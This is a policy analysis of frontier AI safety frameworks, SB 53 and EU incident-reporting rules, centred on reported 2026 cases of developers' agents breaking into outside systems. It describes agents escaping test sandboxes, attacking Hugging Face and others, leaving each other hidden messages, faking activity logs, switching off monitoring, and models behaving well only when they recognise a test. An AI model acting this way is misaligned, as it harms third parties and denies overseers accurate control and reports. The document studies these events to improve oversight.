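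Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The reviewers also chose their own weights and kept their individual grades confidential, so nobody else can reconstruct the result. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one reviewer runs Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. These are reasons to rely more on the evidence the panel cites than on the grades. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous, a finding that is easy to check against the documents.

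In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at companies' safety frameworks. They scored 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

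These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. They published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers who disagree can change it. They scored what a framework promises, but not how good the promise is or whether the company keeps it. A company could earn points for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any model to reach in time. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

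The studies rank developers differently because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework uses more discretionary wording, while the Future of Life Institute's panel put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. A regulator deciding which developer to inspect first could therefore choose differently depending on which study it used.

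Public documents also reveal little about how companies use their own models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they use internally. It suggests that the same list could guide the confidential summaries that California and New York require.

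### Changes that developers leave out of their announcements

A score describes one version of a framework, and companies revise their frameworks often. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through every public version that could be found of 12 developers' frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, firmness or trigger, then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change.

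Eight revisions came with some account of what had changed. These revisions contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to identify 64% of them clearly. For about half of that 64%, the accounts mentioned only the general subject, as when a company says that it made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. They did not mention the other half, or 30% of all the changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

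Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number, and the company's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had committed to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version replaced this commitment with a discretionary clause about outside testing, and OpenAI did not include the change in its 12-item list of changes.

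Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write such announcements may be more eager to describe what they have added.

The study's only author wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's language models did much of the coding and all of the checks on it, and the frameworks being coded included Anthropic's own. The checks agreed well on whether a change was material but less well on whether a company had announced it. The exact percentages could therefore shift by several points, but the general pattern held in every check.

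SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, but not to list what changed. Companies failed to clearly identify 67% of changes after the law took effect, compared with 60% before. There are too few revisions to attribute the rise to the law, but the figures show no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also identify the changes, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

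### Checking a model report against SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 with a system card, or model report. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The table lists the items that SB 53 requires in a model report and how an official could check each one for GPT-5.3-Codex.

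| SB 53 requires | What an official can check | What she must take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Website and a way to contact the developer | Open the site and send a message | Nothing important |
| Release date | Compare it with the day customers got access | When staff began using the model, which the law does not ask for here |
| Languages and kinds of output | Try the product | Very little |
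| Intended uses and restrictions | Read the terms and try forbidden requests | How well the company enforces the terms |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Compare OpenAI's ratings (High in cybersecurity, below High in AI self-improvement) with its framework | Whether the assessments were thorough |
| Results | Repeat any public test on the released model | Results on unreleased versions, and the judgement of OpenAI's own experts |
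| How far outside evaluators took part | Ask the evaluators | Whether they had enough access and time |
| Other steps under the framework | Try to get past the safeguards against misuse | Whether every step happened before release |

The items in the first four rows are the easiest to verify, but an official can learn almost nothing from them about whether the model could cause a catastrophe. For the rest, she depends on the company. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity but could not rule it out. That statement was candid and led the company to be more cautious, but an official who wanted to know how close the model came would need the underlying results, which her office cannot demand.

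SB 53 asks for less information in frameworks and transparency reports than the vetoed SB 1047 did, and it drops that bill's requirement that developers disclose their testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer that redacts something must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. The attorney general might therefore obtain the redacted passages long after the release.

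*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, sets a stricter list for tests of chemical and biological dangers. A report gets full credit only if it gives the scores that would show a dangerous ability to be present or absent, and it must disclose whether the company set those scores before running the test. An official could use these two facts to tell a failed test from a passed one without relying on the company's summary.

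### Accusations that developers broke their own commitments

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nobody appears to have filed a formal complaint.

OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with High cybersecurity capability, to stop them from deceiving OpenAI, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI gave a model this rating and released it without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework, which is against the law.

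OpenAI replied that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

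The critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

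California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the claim is publicly known. OpenAI's position on the wording looks weak only if the framework is as clear as Calvin says, and a court could decide that from the text. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company clarified a binding framework in a report on one model, when it could have amended the framework before the release. It is harder to settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

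In this case, publication allowed a small group with no special access to compare two documents and find an apparent contradiction within a week. Stelling and colleagues found another in 2025, before SB 53 took effect: xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press'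 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California's complaint against OpenAI says the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with "publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the state's allegations, but if this one is true, the case shows how little published reports help an investigator.

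### Why reassuring test results can mislead

The dispute about autonomy depended on which tests were used, and the company chose them. Suppose a model is at the threshold for a dangerous ability, so that any reasonable test has a 50% chance of giving a reassuring result. If the company tries five versions of the test, the chance that at least one gives a reassuring result is 97%. The company could publish that result without being dishonest, because its engineers may look at five conflicting results and sincerely conclude that the reassuring version was the best designed.

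The difficulty of the test also matters. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge is probably weak at biology, but one that fails a very hard test may still know enough to help an amateur. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, which is why the STREAM standard calls for reports to state what each score would prove. Setting the threshold in advance also makes a bad result harder to explain away, provided someone outside the company can confirm when it was set.

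Choosing better tests won't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, it will misbehave about twice, and the company will honestly report a rate of 0.2%. Now suppose its successor misbehaves in 4% of ordinary tasks but recognises 99% of tests. It will fail to recognise only about ten of 1,000 tests and has about a two-in-three chance of behaving well in all ten, so the company will probably report no misbehaviour even though the successor misbehaves twice as often in ordinary tasks.

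A regulator who compared the two reports would conclude that the company had made progress. More tests of the same kind would not reveal her mistake, because the model would recognise those too. She could ask whether the company had looked for signs of recognition, such as in the model's written reasoning, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. She could also compare the test results with records of how the model behaved in real work, but those records can be unreliable too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, the Associated Press reported.

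Neither problem is a reason to doubt an alarming result. An official with little time should therefore ask for more evidence mainly when a report claims that a danger is absent.

### How detailed a framework should be

*Trust but Verify* identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California makes as it implements SB 53. If a company promises, for example, that an outside firm will test every model for at least four weeks before release, an official can check by confirming the dates with the firm. But if the company promises only to seek outside testing "where appropriate", an official can rarely show that it broke the promise.

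Stelling and colleagues found that companies used phrases such as "may consider" in their safety frameworks when describing important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often did not specify who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers concluded that the frameworks work better as internal planning documents than as a way to hold companies to account.

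The argument against demanding more detail is that companies will respond by promising less. A developer can be fined for breaking a commitment in its framework, but not for leaving the commitment out, as long as it still describes its approach to the required topics. A company lawyer who followed the Midas dispute would probably advise replacing "will" with "may". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 basically requires developers to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

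The law gives developers a reason to promise less, but there is little evidence that this has changed their frameworks. If it had, weakening should have become more common after the law took effect. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72% afterwards. That comparison rests on a handful of revisions, and companies knew in advance that the law was coming, so it can't rule the effect out. Companies also weaken their promises for other reasons. Some justified their retreat from pause pledges by pointing to what competitors might do. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company dropped them from the final version in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53.

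A regulator can avoid much of this problem by setting the minimum level of detail itself, so that a company gains nothing by being vaguer than its rivals. The 54% that Stelling and colleagues calculated suggests this is feasible, because at least one company has already accepted each of the practices behind it. The rules could focus on details that are easy to check, such as which tests the company will run, what scores will trigger a safeguard and who can stop a release.

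## What was reported when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into the computer systems of outside companies and, in a few cases, governments. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had asked for the break-ins, most of which happened during evaluations of the models. They were the first test of the incident-reporting laws, which did not clearly require a report on any of them.

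### Which events count and how fast a developer must report them

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

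New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script*, an overview of the reporting rules (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident differently. Its definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is broader than the American definition in most respects, since property damage does not have to reach a billion dollars. But one of these consequences must actually occur, so a model that fooled its developer without further effect would not count. DLA Piper also notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

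Counsel Stack reproduces California's reporting provisions, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the EU's. The Code of Practice adds exact deadlines for the developers that signed it.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The clock starts when | The developer discovers the incident | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe there was one | Not specified | The developer learns that its model was involved |
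| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional, unless the office makes a rule | Possible corrective measures | Every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |

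The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting them. The Commission's guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding.

### How each case came to light

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had informed law enforcement but could not tell whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* describes these events and includes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face's announcement.

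If that claim is right and a briefing counts as a report, OpenAI met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack, because it briefed the European Commission before making its own announcement. But the company has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If its engineers should have recognized the danger then, the briefing came about two months late.

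Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently in response to the attack. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' live systems, Hardwareluxx reports. Anthropic also told the Commission before announcing the results on 30 July.

Two more OpenAI cases came out in September, both through outsiders. In one, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki edited by software developers, to store results, exchange answers and leave hints for later agents from 11 May to 2 July. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's article, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company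 said anything publicly.

On 11 September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

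OpenAI took longest to notify the Australian government. It waited a month after discovering that an agent had broken into the government's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed an inbox for general enquiries. Fischer and Presta describe a similar delay at Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

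In October, Anthropic disclosed several more cases. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department did not process any of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes both cases.

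| Case | When the developer knew | Whom it told | How the public found out | Did a law require a report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | After 16 July, by its own account | European Commission, before 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | California: no, officials say. EU: disputed |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | During its search of past tests | European Commission, before 30 July | Anthropic | California: no clear duty. EU: disputed |
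| DseWiki (OpenAI) | Weeks before it spoke publicly | European Commission, or nobody; accounts conflict | Outside researchers and Reuters, in September | California: no. EU: doubtful |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Unclear | No formal report to the Commission by 18 September | Outside researchers, 11 September | EU: unclear |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | A month before it told the government | Australian government, by email | In the press by 23 September | Australia has no AI reporting law |
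| Three companies (Google) | Nearly two months before it told the public | Unclear | A newspaper's enquiry | No clear duty |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | Unclear | US government | Anthropic, in October | No clear federal duty |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | Late September, for a tip sent in July | Philadelphia police, in early October | Anthropic, in October | No clear duty |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only some of these delays. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in but kept investigating before reporting it. It later apologized and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings. A 72-hour rule that covered the event would have shortened that delay. The Philadelphia police also complained of a delay of about two months, but for most of that time a deadline could not have helped, because Anthropic had not looked and did not know that its model had sent the tip.

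The victim's legal duties were in some ways clearer than the developer's. According to Mondaq's article, a company that an AI agent breaks into has the same duties to notify authorities of a data breach as it would after any other attack. Hugging Face therefore had familiar rules to follow in July, while lawyers were still arguing in October about what OpenAI's legal duties had been.

### The hearing in California

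On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He is right under most of the definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The attack also fell far short of the thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

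The rule on deception is harder to dismiss. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported on 26 August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke faked logs, so the exception for tests may not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception indicated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test.

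Snow spoke more than two weeks before the investigators published these findings. His office cannot demand a developer's logs, so it would have struggled to discover the tampering itself. In September a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office has announced no change in its view of the attack.

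If the office is right, New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no more difference than California's 15-day one, because no report is due for an event outside the definition. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with SB 53. Her committee could not conclude from a lack of reports that developers were complying, since even an attack this prominent did not require one.

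### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. He has a good case, because SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Such incidents could include a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

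Wiener's allies make the broader claim that SB 1047 might have helped prevent the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind that state's AI safety law, also called the veto a mistake.

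Governor Newsom's office answered that he had signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which the state can update as threats change. Eight Californian members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the earlier bill in 2024, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the attack.

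A compulsory report would have added little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly within five days of the victim's announcement. It would have mattered more in the DseWiki case, where OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew for weeks without disclosing the incident, though the bill's definition fits that case less well. The claim about prevention can't be tested because nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. Wiener was also running for Congress when he claimed vindication. Still, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, now want the state to strengthen SB 53.

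### The EU's record

OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not formally report the RubyGems case, although the Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident to the Commission. ABC Color quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirming while discussing DseWiki that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Hennis also understood him to mean a report on DseWiki. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report that case, citing its own coverage of what appear to be the same remarks. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report. He would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot use its date to tell which incident it covered.

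A missing report would not prove a violation. Hennis argues that DseWiki did not meet the legal definition of a reportable incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and chatter on a little-used site is far from serious harm to property. The case for mandatory reporting looks even weaker for RubyGems, if OpenAI's account is accurate. Euractiv infers from the pattern of reporting that OpenAI interprets its duty narrowly and reports only the most serious events.

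Legal opinion is divided on whether even the attack that OpenAI reported had to be reported. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably doesn't cover it. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and passwords, and whether that counts as serious harm to property depends on words that the Act doesn't define. If customers' personal data had leaked, a lawyer could also have argued that the attack infringed data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

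The Commission has a further argument in the separate dispute over whether the Act applies to tests before release. According to Hardwareluxx, the Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to run such a test, but its agents ended up attacking a real company.

Both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suggested that industry claims about AI wiping out humanity could be marketing, but added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

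In December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' answers. No formal investigation had begun, though some earlier coverage had called the inquiry an investigation.

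The planned case may not depend on the reporting duty. Bloomberg's sources said that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then have to prove that the companies prepared badly for their tests, but would not have to settle whether the result was a "serious incident". If it succeeded, developers would face fines for careless testing but would still not know which accidents to report.

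### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, responded to the cases in September. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers:

1. require reports of near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
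4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly;
7. make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The cases most strongly support including testing and internal use in reporting rules, because most of the known incidents began there. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, however, so a careless rule would count every successful test as an incident. The Hugging Face attack suggests that hacking a practice target inside a sealed environment should count as a test result, while breaching the seal should count as an incident even if the model gets no further.

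Near misses are harder to define. Research such as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the term for events that could have caused harm but did not. If OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems and failed, that was a near miss, and no current AI law clearly required a report. But a model that works unsupervised all day may try many things it shouldn't, and an office that received a separate report on each attempt would face the overload Wagner described.

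The number of reports depends on what counts as one incident. DseWiki could have produced 14,666 reports, one for each edit, or a single report for the whole episode. A legislature could ask for one report soon after each serious episode and a quarterly table of minor ones, with the same categories for every developer. It could also exempt events that a working safeguard stopped, much as the NRC exempts some failures when a backup could have done the same job. An official could still see from the table if attempts to leave test environments had doubled since the previous quarter.

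For five days, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, so it didn't know which developer to ask for help. On DseWiki, researchers could name OpenAI because the agents identified themselves. Such self-identification is weak evidence because an agent can claim to be anything, and a developer could plausibly deny responsibility. An identifier that only the developer could issue would be stronger evidence, although an agent that had escaped its controls might remove it.

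Preserving data seems the easiest of the seven to defend. Anthropic could search 140,000 old test runs only because it still had the records. If it had deleted everything after 30 days, it could not have traced a police tip sent in July when it looked in September. The faked logs at OpenAI suggest that developers should also keep a copy where the model cannot reach it. Storage costs money and logs may contain customers' private data, but these are smaller concerns for tests than for ordinary use.

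The argument for independent investigation is that the developer otherwise decides what investigators may examine. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access on the condition that they not assess how well its safeguards had worked. A compulsory investigation could be expensive and delay the company's own repairs, so the law should reserve it for serious events. The developer should not decide which events are serious, because it would have a reason to call the next attack minor.

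The best single piece of evidence supports GovAI's wish for shared lessons. If OpenAI's disclosure did prompt Anthropic's search, it led Anthropic to find three break-ins. Neither the EU nor the American states require developers to share such lessons. OpenAI's announcement reached Anthropic because the victim had already gone public.

### Would safe harbours get more reports?

A candid report can set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer says such a report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically leads to punishment or a shutdown (Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). His colleague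 Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, in which companies sometimes discover defects that neither customers nor regulators can see.

The companies' legal risk is probably more civil than criminal. According to Fischer and Presta, the main American computer-crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and no one at these companies appears to have intended that. California's attorney general announced an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November.

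The 2026 cases cannot show whether fear of lawsuits stopped anyone from disclosing a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July break-ins without a safe harbour, but Hugging Face had already made the first one public. OpenAI was slower to disclose the Medicare and DseWiki cases, and in the Australian case it said it wanted to complete its investigation. Embarrassment or disorganization could explain the delays as well as legal advice could.

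A narrow safe harbour could stop officials from using the contents of a report to punish the company, but let them punish it with evidence from elsewhere and let victims sue. It could also protect only prompt reports, as American aviation does by giving pilots 10 days to report. Such a rule would not have protected OpenAI over the Medicare break-in, because the company waited a month to report it. The drawback of a narrow safe harbour is that the company remains liable to victims, which is its strongest incentive to conceal a serious accident.

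Hennis thinks that even the Code of Practice's weaker assurance, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, may have encouraged OpenAI to report events it was not required to report. This depends on his view that OpenAI reported DseWiki, but Euractiv contradicts that view.

### Australia's review and the American federal process

The Australian government called the Medicare break-in unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A review by several agencies, led by the prime minister's department, produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all in November. According to Piper Alderman, the review asks the government to:

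- consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour (unintended actions by a model) and of cyber incidents that agents cause;
- explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities;
- consider changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

Australia has accepted a recommendation to "consider" requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, which commits it to very little. But misaligned behaviour is a much wider category than the incidents California requires companies to report, and it would have covered the Medicare break-in without proof of injury. The planned regulator would presumably receive the reports. Australia has not yet decided what counts as an incident or how quickly companies must report one.

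Members of the US Congress introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The FRONTIER Act includes provisions on incident reporting. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let federal officials intervene in an emergency.

The administration acted faster than Congress. In early October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for these disclosures. A day later, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for handling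 incidents during training and testing.

According to Hoefer, the practices define a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines its operator's limits, controls or security measures. An event counts even if no one outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

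The Hugging Face attack plainly fits this definition, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications do too. DseWiki probably fits, since some agents tried to get around their restrictions there. The false police tip is harder to classify without knowing what limits Anthropic had set. Developers following the practices would also keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. These steps cover several of GovAI's recommendations and go well beyond what California requires.

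The Force says that developers "must" disclose, but Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required it as of the end of November. The three agencies' practices are voluntary. Companies may cooperate anyway, because they want the administration's goodwill and because NIST, like NASA in aviation, has no power to punish those that report their own incidents to it. The process will face a harder test when a company has an incident that nobody outside it has noticed.

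### How much goes unreported

The known cases show that a developer can keep a significant incident from the public for weeks or months. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of incidents. A victim exposed one case, independent researchers exposed two, and another came out after a newspaper asked questions. Anthropic found some of its own incidents by searching old records. Apart from OpenAI's irregular activity in May, there is little public evidence that a developer's routine monitoring caught an incident as it happened.

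Nearly all of these cases also left traces on someone else's computers. If an agent had deceived its overseers entirely inside the developer's own network, no victim would have complained and no researcher could have counted its edits. The public record therefore probably contains too few internal incidents, the ones regulators most need developers to report. If other incidents take as long to discover as the Philadelphia tip, some from the autumn of 2026 will not become public until 2027.

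The only estimate of how often break-ins happen is a rough one from Anthropic's search, which found three in 140,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar runs would lead to about 21 break-ins. But the estimate comes from one company's tests, some of which had a faulty barrier to the internet, and it includes only the break-ins that the company's reviewers recognized. It would be a poor guide to how often break-ins happen during training or everyday internal use.

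California's first yearly report, due on 1 January 2027, will count only the critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office does not consider the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident. The report could accurately list zero incidents for a year in which agents attacked several companies.

A regulator could do better with a method that ecologists use to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. Suppose a developer's confidential list has 12 incidents for a year, outside researchers independently find eight, and four appear on both lists. The researchers found a third of the developer's incidents. If they also found a third of all incidents, the total would be 24. The two lists together contain 16, so eight incidents would be on neither list.

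The estimate would probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists. It would still be more informative than a count of reports, and it requires only that the developer disclose every incident it knows about, including those below the legal threshold. The AI Office may already have part of one list, because in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred at each company.

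## Who checks the reports when developers hold most of the expertise

The safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels is mainly responsible for reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about their incidents and deciding whether to believe them. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in this unit. Later counts were slightly lower. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit at 36 people in late July 2026, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that cites Politico, put it at 37.

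The Fed had 15 full-time staff for Silicon Valley Bank. At that rate, 37 officials could cover two developers, with seven left for all the others.

### How large the gap is

The AI Office as a whole has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Christoph pointed out in May 2026 that amendments to the AI Act would add more, including sole supervision of the products that developers build on their own models. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety.

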